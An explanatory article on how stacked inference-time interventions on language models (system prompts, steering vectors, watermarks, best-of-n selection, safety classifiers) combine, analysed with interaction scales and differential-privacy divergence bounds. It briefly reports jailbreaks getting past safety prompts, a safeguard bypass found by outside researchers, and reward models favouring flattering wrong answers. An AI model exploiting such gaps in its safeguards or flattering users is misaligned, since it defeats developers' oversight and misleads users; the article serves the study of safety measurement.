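# How layered inference-time interventions on language models combine, and what this does to alignment

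## Layers around a language model

Inference-time interventions are mechanisms that change a trained language model's output without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Companies rarely offer the bare model to the public. They place instructions before the user's message, adjust the network's internal state, hide a signal in the choice of words, generate several answers and keep one, or have a second model block answers that look harmful. Each such mechanism is a layer around the model. The stages of computation inside the model are called "network layers".

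Developers mostly test these layers one at a time, but users get the output of all of them together. This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because a layer that seems harmless on its own may weaken another.

The base distribution, p(y | x), is the probability the model gives to each possible answer y to a request x with no intervention applied. The served distribution, q(y | x), is the probability that the user receives y after all layers have acted. Two products with the same base distribution can have very different served distributions. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one set of model weights as two products. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers, which hand requests about cybersecurity to an older model,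 Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

### One request through five layers

A pharmacy might run an assistant on a language model, and a customer might ask it, "Ibuprofen is fine with my blood pressure tablets, right?" The request is harmless. An accurate answer would warn that ibuprofen can weaken several blood pressure drugs and strain the kidneys.

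The first layer is the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is placed before the user's message. Here it might tell the model to be brief and to refer doubtful cases to the pharmacist. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit for combining interventions and represents this kind of control as p_θ(σ(x)), where σ is a function that rewrites or extends the input and θ is the model's weights, which stay the same.

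How much of the network a changed context affects seems to depend on the instruction. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the internal activations of 17 models with and without each of 20 system prompts, and counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below a set threshold. Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, and prompts that fix an output format changed 44.5%. Safety instructions changed 7.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 4.9% for near-empty prompts. Usama and Chang think this explains why jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safeguards) so often get past safety prompts. That may be right, but their 100 test queries were general ones. An operator would want a safety instruction to barely change the answers to harmless questions, and the experiment did not test what the same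 instructions do when a request is harmful. There is also some evidence that safety prompts do change behaviour. Anthropic found that its new model had got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reports that updating the system prompt of its chat product largely fixed the problem.

Next comes the forward pass, the computation that turns the context into token probabilities. A steering vector acts here. It is a fixed direction v, which researchers usually derive from the model's activations on contrasting examples, and the software adds it to the activations h at a chosen network layer:

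h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes against the behaviour. Miehling and colleagues subtract a vector for sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In their printed example, the unsteered model sides with a user who has stated an opinion, while the steered model gives a more balanced reply. The pharmacy might use such a vector because the customer's "right?" invites agreement. The same researchers also varied the strength of a related method, which makes the network attend more to chosen parts of the prompt. They found an optimal strength, beyond which stronger steering harmed both the quality of the answers and the instruction-following it was meant to improve.

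At least one large provider, Anthropic, has planned to use steering vectors on public traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the original documentation of Claude Fable 5, which described hidden safeguards for requests for help with frontier AI development. These safeguards would modify prompts, apply steering vectors or slightly adjust weights on roughly 0.03% of traffic, without notifying the user. Researchers protested, and within about a day Anthropic decided to make the safeguards visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Hidden layers make it harder to test a served model from outside, because the tester cannot know which of them produced a given answer.

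Once the network has computed a probability for each candidate token, the software draws one. A watermark uses a key to put a statistical signal into the choice of tokens, so that a holder of the key can later identify the text as machine-made. Some schemes raise the probabilities of a set of tokens selected by the key, while others leave the probabilities unchanged and replace the random numbers used in the draw. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) places Claude's watermark in the second group. A secret key and the few preceding words determine which of the plausible words comes next, so the watermark can't add a signal where only one word is plausible.

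Other settings act at the same point as the watermark and can interfere with it. Developers can set a "temperature", which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, or use top_p and top_k to exclude unlikely tokens. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older Claude models may not carry the watermark reliably when a developer changes any of these settings from its default. The page does not discuss effects on safety, but it is a provider's own record that one inference-time setting can disrupt another.

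Best-of-n selection repeats everything so far n times. A reward model, a separate network trained to score answers (usually on human preferences), rates each finished answer, and the system serves the one with the highest rating:

y* = the yᵢ among y₁, …, yₙ for which r(x, yᵢ) is largest

Rejection sampling is closely related to best-of-n sampling, but discards answers until one passes a test. Both methods leave the model's computation unchanged and can serve only answers the model has drawn, but they can greatly change how often each answer is served. Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a warm, reassuring but wrong reply about ibuprofen, which the language model writes 5% of the time. With ten draws, the chance that this reply appears at least once, and is therefore selected, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the steering vector cuts the 5% to 1%, the error rate falls by 4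 percentage points without selection, but by about 30 points with best-of-ten, from 40% to about 10%. Testing the vector on its own would therefore understate its value to this pharmacy.

The last layer is a safety classifier, a separate model that judges an input or output and blocks it if it looks harmful. It changes neither the text nor the probabilities of the candidate answers; it decides whether the user may have the answer. If u(y | x) is the distribution that reaches an output classifier, c(x, y) is 1 for answers it blocks and 0 for the rest, and B(x) is the total probability of blocked answers, then

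q(y | x) = u(y | x) · [1 − c(x, y)] + B(x) · f(y | x)

where f is whatever the user gets instead. That may be a fixed refusal or, as with Fable 5, the answer of a weaker model. Real systems complicate the picture, because classifiers can also act on the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* distinguishes blocks that arrive before any output from blocks that cut an answer off midway. The pharmacy's customer could lose a correct answer at this stage simply because it names drugs and doses.

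*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts its methods by where they act. Prompts, decoding methods and classifiers are external controls, which work without access to the model's weights. Steering vectors are internal manipulations. A third tier covers systems in which several models check one another.

### Measures of alignment

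Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It depends on the set of requests, the effort the attacker puts into disguising them, and the judge that labels the answers, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable. False refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

A truthfulness score is the share of questions the model answers truthfully, often on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. A model can avoid falsehoods by never committing to an answer, so researchers tend to also report how informative the answers are. A reward score is the average rating a reward model gives the answers. It has no natural unit, and it is somewhat suspect when the system under test uses best-of-n, because choosing the answers a reward model rates highest automatically raises that model's score.

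Attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, because a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Bai and colleagues describe milder cases, in which a system becomes safer by being less helpful. They warn that guardrails and decoding methods can suppress harmless outputs when combined, even if each seems acceptable alone.

The history of Fable 5 shows how much the second number can change. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic stated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company had deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Both statements can be true, because the average over all sessions can be low even when one group of users has almost every query blocked. After the company rewrote the classifier's rules and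 retrained it, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85% in its tests. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a new classifier increased the number of harmless coding requests flagged. Anthropic introduced it after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The post doesn't say how many more harmless requests it flags, so readers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

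Some studies report a defence's side effects as well as its effectiveness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on an earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards, tested its defence against jailbreaks and also counted refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled from real users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38% and the amount of computation by 23.7%. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four systems on weaknesses found per thousand attack queries, computation used, and refusals in the first week of deployment. Refusals on live traffic only approximate false refusals, since some live requests are harmful and should be refused. Studies of systems with a fallback model also have to state whether a weaker answer from that model counts as a refusal.

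### The interaction effect

In an invented example, a laboratory sends harmful requests to a model in four set-ups. The bare model gives unsafe answers to 4% of them. The share is 10% with layer A, 7% with layer B, and 25% with both. Is 25% more than we would expect from the two layers' separate effects?

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial tests two treatments at once. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write p₀₀ for the rate with neither treatment, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the rates with one, and p₁₁ for the rate with both. On the additive scale the interaction is

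p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 25 − 10 − 7 + 4 = 12 percentage points

Layer A alone added 6 points to the rate and layer B alone added 3, so adding the effects predicts a combined rate of 13%. The same results also show that A multiplied the rate by 2.5 and B by 1.75, and multiplying the effects predicts 17.5%. Walter and Belo also consider a third scale, which multiplies odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence).

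| Scale | Predicted rate with both layers | Interaction if the observed rate is 25% | Interaction if the observed rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 13% | +12 points | +2 points |
| Multiplicative | 17.5% | ratio of 1.43 | ratio of 0.86 |
| Odds ratio | 16.7% | ratio of 1.66 | ratio of 0.88 |

On the two ratio scales, 1 means no interaction. At 25%, the layers do more harm together than their separate effects predict on every scale. At 15%, even the direction of the interaction depends on the scale, because the layers do more harm together than addition predicts but less than multiplication predicts. Walter and Belo point out that no interaction on one scale directly implies interaction on another. A claim that two layers "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without a scale.

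The choice of scale should depend on the purpose. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, notes general agreement that the additive scale suits public health, where absolute numbers of cases matter, and favors the multiplicative scale where causes act in successive stages. A provider that wants to know how many more users will see unsafe answers should therefore use the additive scale. The multiplicative scale is a more natural starting point for two classifiers in a row, where the second receives only what the first let through. Where no scale is named, "interaction effect" means the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which is the additive version.

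Interactions are also hard to detect, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates. If the laboratory had used a separate set of 100 requests for each set-up, the 95% margin of error around the 12 points would also be about 12 points, and the result would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 500 requests each, the margin would be a little over 5 points. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials of this design are often too small to detect interactions, and tests of language models with a few dozen prompts per condition may be too small as well.

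### Bounding, predicting and measuring joint effects

Bai and colleagues list the composition of layered interventions as one of four open problems in their field. They judge that prompts, guardrails and decoding methods cannot give formal safety guarantees on their own, and that pipelines that combine them remain underexplored. This problem can be split into three questions. Can researchers bound the joint effect in advance? If not, can they predict it from separate tests? Or do they have to run the full combination and measure it?

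A bound on the combined effect requires a guarantee for each layer that holds for any distribution the layer receives. If a proof showed that layer A can multiply the probability of any answer by at most 2.5, and layer B by at most 1.75, then the two in sequence could not raise a 4% rate above 17.5%. The rate in the example reached 25% because the measured factors were not guarantees. They described each layer on the bare model, and at least one layer had a stronger effect when combined with the other. Best-of-n does have such a guarantee. The system can serve an answer only if at least one of n draws produced it, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by at most n. For the wrong reply about ibuprofen, this gives a ceiling of 50%, while the actual probability is 40%. More general guarantees use divergences, which measure how far one distribution lies from another. A valid bound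 can still be too loose to be useful.

Prediction applies a rule such as addition or multiplication to the results for single layers, which saves a great deal of testing if the rule holds. Miehling and colleagues are cautious about this, since they think each intervention's contribution to the final output is poorly understood, largely because of non-linear interactions. They combined the attention method described above with a decoding method that searches ahead among possible continuations, and tested the pair on TruthfulQA with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The pair could reach better trade-offs between truthfulness and informativeness than either method alone, though this is a single result on a small model. The researchers hypothesize that the first method supplies better candidates for the second to choose from, much as the steering vector did for best-of-ten in the pharmacy.

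Measuring how layers combine doesn't require a theory, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of layers. Five layers that are each on or off give 32 set-ups, before anyone varies a steering strength, a classifier threshold or the order in which the layers are applied. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in the two months after its release, and each change produced a served distribution that the launch tests had not covered.

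## What differential privacy proves about combination

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. It limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Researchers have proved how these limits add up when someone runs many procedures on the same data. A provider with several layers around a model would like a similar guarantee.

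Privacy researchers need such theorems because releases that look harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a medical database that answers two questions: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both answers concern large groups, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait.

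### The definition

The remedy is to add noise. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, for example a count plus a random number. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

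The parameter ε limits the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. The parameter δ allows for rare failures, and the guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, such as publishing the whole dataset, and therefore says it must be extremely small.

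Vadhan also defines the privacy loss of an output y:

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] )

The loss is positive if y is evidence that the dataset was x, and negative if y is evidence for x′. Two measures of distance between distributions P and Q are based on this loss. The max divergence D∞(P‖Q) is the largest log ratio over all outcomes, and the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average log ratio when outcomes come from P. Pure ε-differential privacy means that the max divergence between M(x) and M(x′) is at most ε in both directions for all neighbouring datasets x and x′.

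Both measures apply to any pair of distributions, including the base and served distributions of a language model, but they treat rare outcomes very differently. Suppose a layer raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The max divergence from base to served model is 4.6, the logarithm of 100, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, call max divergence "brittle" because a change in a tiny part of the distribution can alter it dramatically. This sensitivity is probably an advantage for someone worried about rare catastrophic answers.

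### Adding up the losses

Suppose an analyst runs k mechanisms on the same data and an observer sees all k outputs. *Composition Theorems* (Roth, 2011) proves basic composition in a few lines. The probability of the whole sequence of outputs is a product, in which each factor is the probability of one output given the earlier ones. Switching to a neighbouring dataset multiplies each factor by at most e^ε, and so multiplies the product by at most e^(kε). The epsilons therefore add up, as do the deltas, even if the analyst chooses each mechanism after seeing the earlier outputs.

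A hundred mechanisms, each with ε = 0.1, therefore have a combined ε of 10. That is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) points out that no better general bound can be proved for pure differential privacy.

An analyst who accepts a small additional failure probability δ′ can do better. In 2010 Dwork and colleagues proved that k mechanisms, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

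ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

For the hundred mechanisms at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05. The total ε is about 6.3 instead of 10, and the factor falls from 22,000 to about 550.

The saving comes from losses partly cancelling. For example, a mechanism might report a person's true answer to a yes-or-no question 52.5% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Each report has a privacy loss of either +0.1 or −0.1, with an average of only 0.005. After 100 independent reports, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches 10 only if every report has a loss of +0.1, which has a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁸. Basic composition covers even this case, so its bound is 10. Advanced composition gives a smaller bound by allowing the total loss to exceed it with probability at most δ′.

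The general proof has the same two steps. Dwork and colleagues first show that if no loss exceeds ε, the average loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² when ε is small. They then apply Azuma's inequality, which limits the chance that the total loss is far above its average. The inequality does not require the outputs to be independent, so it also covers an analyst who adapts to earlier outputs.

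Advanced composition relies on concentration, so it improves on simple addition only when there are many small terms. For five mechanisms at ε = 0.1 and the same δ′, the formula gives about 1.2, which is worse than the 0.5 from simple addition. It gives a smaller total than addition only from the 35th mechanism on. A stack of five layers would therefore gain nothing from advanced composition, even if the theorem applied to layers.

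Rényi accounting keeps track of the losses in a different way. The Rényi divergence of order λ is

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E[ (P(y)/Q(y))^(λ−1) ], with y drawn from P

Large losses count for more as λ grows. The measure approaches KL divergence as λ approaches 1 and max divergence as λ becomes very large. An analyst adds up the Rényi divergence bounds of all mechanisms at each order and converts the total into ε and δ only at the end. Mironov proposed Rényi differential privacy in 2017. According to *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021), it has become a major building block of software for private deep learning because its accounting is tighter and more intuitive.

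*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a pure ε guarantee limits the Rényi divergence of order λ to λε²/2. For the hundred mechanisms together, the coefficient ρ is therefore 100 · 0.1²/2 = 0.5. The conversion formula ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ′)) then gives 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8. A refined version of the advanced composition theorem gives the same 5.8, so about 0.5 of the original 6.3 came from looseness in the proof.

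### Setting the parameters along the way

Advanced composition lets the analyst choose mechanisms in response to earlier outputs, but the analyst must fix every ε in advance. A layered system might not meet this condition, for instance if it steers a model more strongly after an early part of the answer looks suspicious.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) showed that the advanced composition formula is not valid if the parameters are chosen during the process and then inserted into it, and proposed two replacements. A privacy filter is a rule that stops the process before its privacy loss exceeds a total fixed beforehand. A privacy odometer gives a running upper bound on the loss so far, which holds with high probability. The first filters had constants too large for practical use, but Whitehouse and colleagues later built one that matches advanced composition, including its constants.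 The analyst fixes the total, keeps a running sum of the squares of the epsilons, and must stop before that sum crosses a threshold. They conclude that full adaptivity barely weakens the guarantee. Researchers are still studying how much adaptivity weakens it, and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) tries to characterise the filters for which there is no weakening.

### Tokens compose, layers form a chain

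To apply these theorems to a language model, one can replace the two neighbouring datasets with two versions of the model, such as one with a watermark and one without. The bound then limits how much the watermark can change the probability of what users see.

The theorems fit successive tokens well because the user sees every token and each one becomes part of the context for the next, which is the adaptive setting the theorems cover. Suppose a layer changes the probability of each next token by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction, whatever the text so far. For an answer of 500 tokens at ε = 0.01, basic composition gives a total ε of 5, and advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ gives about 1.2.

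The condition "in either direction" excludes some common settings, such as top_p. The tokens that top_p removes have zero probability, so the log ratio from the base distribution to the served one is infinite. Basic composition still works in the opposite direction and can limit how much likelier any text becomes. The square-root saving no longer follows, because its proof requires limits in both directions.

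Privacy losses from individual tokens can add up to a lot in practice. PMixED protects private training text by keeping each token's distribution close to that of a public model, and it divides a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens it will serve. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, compared it with their own method on GPT-2-small, a small, old model. PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement that the private text could bring, and only 1% to 3% at a million tokens. This percentage falls as the number of tokens grows because each token gets less of the budget, which forces its distribution closer to the public model's, not because the models inside PMixED get worse.

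Successive layers are a different case. The user sees only the final answer, so there is no sequence of outputs whose losses might cancel. Let p₀ be the base distribution, p₁ the distribution after the first layer, and so on up to the served distribution p_k. For any answer y,

p_k(y)/p₀(y) = [p₁(y)/p₀(y)] · [p₂(y)/p₁(y)] · … · [p_k(y)/p_{k−1}(y)]

Taking logarithms and then the maximum over answers gives

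D∞(p_k‖p₀) ≤ D∞(p₁‖p₀) + D∞(p₂‖p₁) + … + D∞(p_k‖p_{k−1})

This is the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Privacy theory uses this argument, but not in its theorems on repeated releases. Vadhan applies it to "group privacy", turning one dataset into another by changing a single record at a time and adding up the steps.

A chain gets no square-root saving, because every layer can push the same answer in the same direction. A hundred layers with a max divergence of 0.1 each could raise a one-in-a-million answer to a probability of about 2%. The total divergence bound is therefore 10, rather than the 6.3 that the square-root saving would give. The failure allowance δ also grows faster than under composition. In Vadhan's bound, it can reach k · e^(kε) · δ over k steps, compared with kδ for repeated releases. With a hundred steps at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶,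 this is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. With five steps, it is only 0.000008.

Dwork and colleagues note that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The invented laboratory results from earlier, with unsafe rates of 4% for the bare model, 10% with layer A and 25% with both layers, show how much this can matter. If we count only whether an answer is unsafe, the three distributions are this far apart:

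| Step | KL divergence | Max divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From the bare model to layer A | 0.034 | 0.916 |
| From layer A to both layers | 0.092 | 0.916 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.126 | 1.833 |
| From the bare model to both layers, measured directly | 0.273 | 1.833 |

A provider who measured the KL divergence of each step and added the results would report less than half the true figure. The mistake is easy to make because researchers commonly use KL divergence to describe how far best-of-n moves a model. For max divergence, the sum is an upper bound, and here it equals the true figure.

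Each term in the sum must describe the layer's effect within the stack, which can differ from its effect on the bare model. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its definition covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets, and its composition theorems assume that each mechanism keeps its guarantee whatever the earlier mechanisms output.

### Refusing, resampling and selecting

The post-processing lemma shows that applying any function, fixed or random, to a private mechanism's output causes no further privacy loss. Vadhan proves this first for a fixed function, where any event about the result is also an event about the original output, so the original bound applies. A random function is an average over fixed ones, and averaging preserves the bound.

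A classifier that replaces a blocked answer with a refusal is post-processing. If two versions of a model are within (ε, δ) of each other, they stay that close after the same classifier filters their answers. The same holds when a blocked answer goes to a weaker model, as long as the routing doesn't depend on which version produced the answer.

The comparison here is between the watermarked and unwatermarked models, both with the classifier. The lemma does not limit how far the classifier itself moves the served distribution from the base distribution. That distance may be large, since the classifier reduces the probability of blocked answers to zero and makes refusals much more likely.

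Drawing new answers until one passes the classifier is not post-processing. It is conditioning: the system serves the distribution of answers given that they pass, which means dividing every probability by the pass rate. An upstream layer can change the pass rate as well as the answers. Suppose a steering vector changes no probability by more than a factor of two, and the classifier misses one kind of bad answer:

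| | Without steering | With steering | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer that passes | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Good answer that passes | 49% | 24.5% | 0.5 |
| Answer that the classifier blocks | 50% | 73.5% | 1.47 |
| Bad answers served, if blocked answers become refusals | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Bad answers served, if the system resamples | 2% | 7.5% | 3.8 |

With resampling, the steering vector nearly quadruples the rate of bad answers. The increase can be at most fourfold, because the numerator and the pass rate can each change by a factor of two. In general, an upstream max divergence of ε in both directions can become 2ε. Vadhan finds the same doubling when he applies Bayes' rule to what an observer believes after seeing an output. Any failure allowance δ also grows, because it is divided by the pass rate. If only one draft in a thousand passes, a δ of 10⁻⁶ contributes 10⁻³.

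So two systems with the same classifier can have different guarantees depending on what they do after blocking an answer. Refusing is easier to reason about than trying again, though users who asked something harmless would presumably prefer a second attempt.

Best-of-n selection is post-processing, but its input is a set of n answers. If an upstream layer has a max divergence of ε on one answer, basic composition gives a divergence of at most nε on n independent answers, and selecting one of them adds nothing. The divergence comes close to nε only for answers that the reward model ranks low. Suppose the reward model ranks refusals last, and a layer raises the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. With best-of-ten, the user gets a refusal only if all ten drafts are refusals, and the probability of that rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The layer thus multiplies the refusal rate by 1.2 on single answers and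 by 6.2 after best-of-ten, though the latter rate remains small. For the answer that the reward model ranks first, selection cannot increase the factor. The pharmacy's steering vector cut the rate of the wrong but highly rated reply fivefold on single answers and about fourfold after best-of-ten.

### Closeness is not safety

The largest gap in the analogy is that differential privacy limits changes in probabilities whether or not they are welcome. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result. They don't count this harm as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

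A small max divergence between the base and served distributions means that the layers have not made any answer much likelier. If the base model gives unsafe answers to 40% of harmful requests, a served model very close to it will give them about as often. A good safety layer therefore has to change the distribution a lot. Cutting that 40% to 1% requires a max divergence of at least 3.7, measured from the base distribution to the served one. A provider could limit only increases in an answer's probability, which would leave the layers free to remove answers. But refusals would still use up the allowed increase, because they are also answers and the safety layer makes them likelier.

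The failure allowance, δ, needs care for a similar reason. A δ of 10⁻⁶ may be sensible in a privacy proof but can be too large for a rare harm. If the base model produces a catastrophic answer once in ten million requests, a bound with this δ allows a rate about eleven times as high, even at ε = 0. The bound is informative about a harm only if δ is well below the harm's base rate.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani give experimental evidence that a privacy guarantee need not change what a model outputs. Their method uses PAC privacy instead of differential privacy. PAC privacy limits how much an observer can infer about a secret from the model's output. They made a model memorise a planted string and set the privacy budget so that an observer could do no better than chance at telling whether the string had been in the private data. The system still produced the string at essentially the same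 rate.

Two recent methods apply differential privacy to the intervention layers themselves, and their guarantees are easy to misread as limits on behaviour. *PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses steering vectors that an organisation derives from confidential examples, such as patient records. For each example, it computes the difference in activations between a desirable and an undesirable completion. It then limits the length of each difference, averages the differences and adds Gaussian noise. If steering each network layer is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then steering s network layers is (sε, sδ)-differentially private by basic composition. Everything the model later does with the noisy vectors is post-processing, so it can answer any number of queries without weakening this guarantee.

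The guarantee protects the examples used to build the steering vector. It would be exactly the same if the operator reversed the sign of the steering strength, which in an illustration by Goel and colleagues turns a vector for factual answers into one that encourages hallucination. Only experiments can show whether the steering helps. Goel and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and report that the noise reduced performance only slightly compared with ordinary steering.

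*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) does something similar for best-of-n, protecting the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Before selection, it adds random noise of scale 2Δ/ε to each reward score, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. At ε = 0.8, one person's data can change the probability of any served answer by a factor of at most 2.2. Selection among 100 candidates may still multiply an answer's probability by up to 100 relative to the language model. Noisy selection also uses more of the privacy budget with each answer, whereas a noisy steering vector uses it only once. The paper therefore also proposes a version based on rejection sampling, which uses less of the budget when the sampler stops early and so leaves more for later queries.

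Their noise does improve behaviour in one respect. As n grows, ordinary best-of-n increasingly picks answers that the reward model has mistakenly scored too high, and the noise reduces this effect. In their example, any ε above about 0.8 requires no more noise than good selection would use anyway. They prove this with a second theorem, which compares the quality of the served answers with that of an ideal policy. Unlike the privacy proof, this theorem needs assumptions about the size and distribution of the reward model's errors and about how well the language model covers good answers.

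## A worked divergence account of a layered system

If every layer has a known maximum divergence, the triangle inequality gives a limit for the whole stack. How useful that limit is depends on the numbers. The example below and its totals are invented, but most of its formulas come from published studies.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes answers of 200 tokens. A steering vector shifts the score of every candidate token by at most 0.1, and a watermark adds 2 to the scores of the tokens it favours. The system writes four drafts and picks the one that the reward model rates highest. If a filter rejects this answer, the system starts again. For every request, the filter accepts 95% of the answers it receives. With only the system prompt in place, 0.1% of answers are harmful. How high could the other layers push that figure?

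The account uses max divergence because, if the total is D, no answer or set of answers can become more than e^D times as likely.

### Selection and filtering

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of best-of-n answers, assuming that no two answers get the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The system serves y if all n drafts score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

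q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) and F⁻(y) lie between 0 and 1 and differ by p(y), so their nth powers differ by at most n · p(y). The max divergence is therefore at most ln n, which is 1.39 for four drafts.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-four returns the better one 15 times out of 16, and the KL divergence is 0.46. In this case the divergence can never exceed ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is nearly exact when answers vary so much that the same one rarely appears twice.

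The same researchers suggest that their bound could help compliance teams guarantee that a served model stays close to a safe reference model. But KL divergence is a poor basis for such a guarantee when harms are rare. A KL divergence of 0.64 alone would allow the harm rate to rise from 0.1% to 15%, whereas the max divergence of best-of-four caps the rate at 0.4%.

The filter with redrawing divides the probability of every acceptable answer by the acceptance rate a. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is therefore ln(1/a), and its max divergence is the same. When a is 95%, both are about 0.05.

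### Costs that grow with every token

Steering and watermarking act on each token. The network gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Adding δ to the logits of favoured tokens multiplies their probabilities by e^δ before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The rescaling divides every probability by the same factor, which lies between 1 and e^δ, so no token's probability can change by more than a factor of e^δ in either direction.

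*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proves this limit with tools from differential privacy. It also proves that the Rényi divergence of order λ is at most λδ²/8 per token, so the KL divergence is at most δ²/8. Both results hold for any preceding text. With δ = 2, the value in the paper's main experiments, the max divergence is at most 2 per token, or 400 for a 200-token answer.

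The exact KL divergence depends on how much probability the favoured tokens already had. If this share is M before the watermark and m after it, then Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, give the divergence as

KL = m · δ − ln(1 − M + M · e^δ)

If the favoured tokens hold a quarter of the probability, the watermark raises their share to 71%, which produces a KL divergence of 0.47. If this happens at every step, the divergence for the whole answer is 94. This is close to the worst case, since no value of M gives more than about 0.474 per token. Where the favoured tokens already hold 99%, the divergence is only 0.006. The same bias can therefore have quite different effects in different contexts and models, as Deng and colleagues emphasise. Across 12 combinations of model and watermark, a related KL measure correlated at 0.93 with the rise in perplexity (a measure of how improbable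 a text is under a language model, which researchers often use as a proxy for fluency).

A similar argument applies to steering. If the steering vector moves each logit by at most b, up or down, one token can gain b while all others lose b. The max divergence is therefore at most 2b per token, and the KL divergence is at most b²/2 per token. For b = 0.1 and 200 tokens, the totals are at most 40 and 1, respectively.

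The value of b in this entry is hard to determine. Later network layers transform the steering vector in ways that depend on the text, so the steering strength alone doesn't determine how far the logits will move. Developers can measure the shift on test prompts, but other texts could produce a larger one.

### The system prompt

A developer cannot know in advance a useful bound on the divergence a system prompt will cause. For example, an instruction to answer only in French makes almost every token of the usual English answer very unlikely. The account therefore starts from the model with its system prompt in place. The 0.1% figure applies only to that model and prompt on a particular mix of requests, so a new prompt requires a new measurement.

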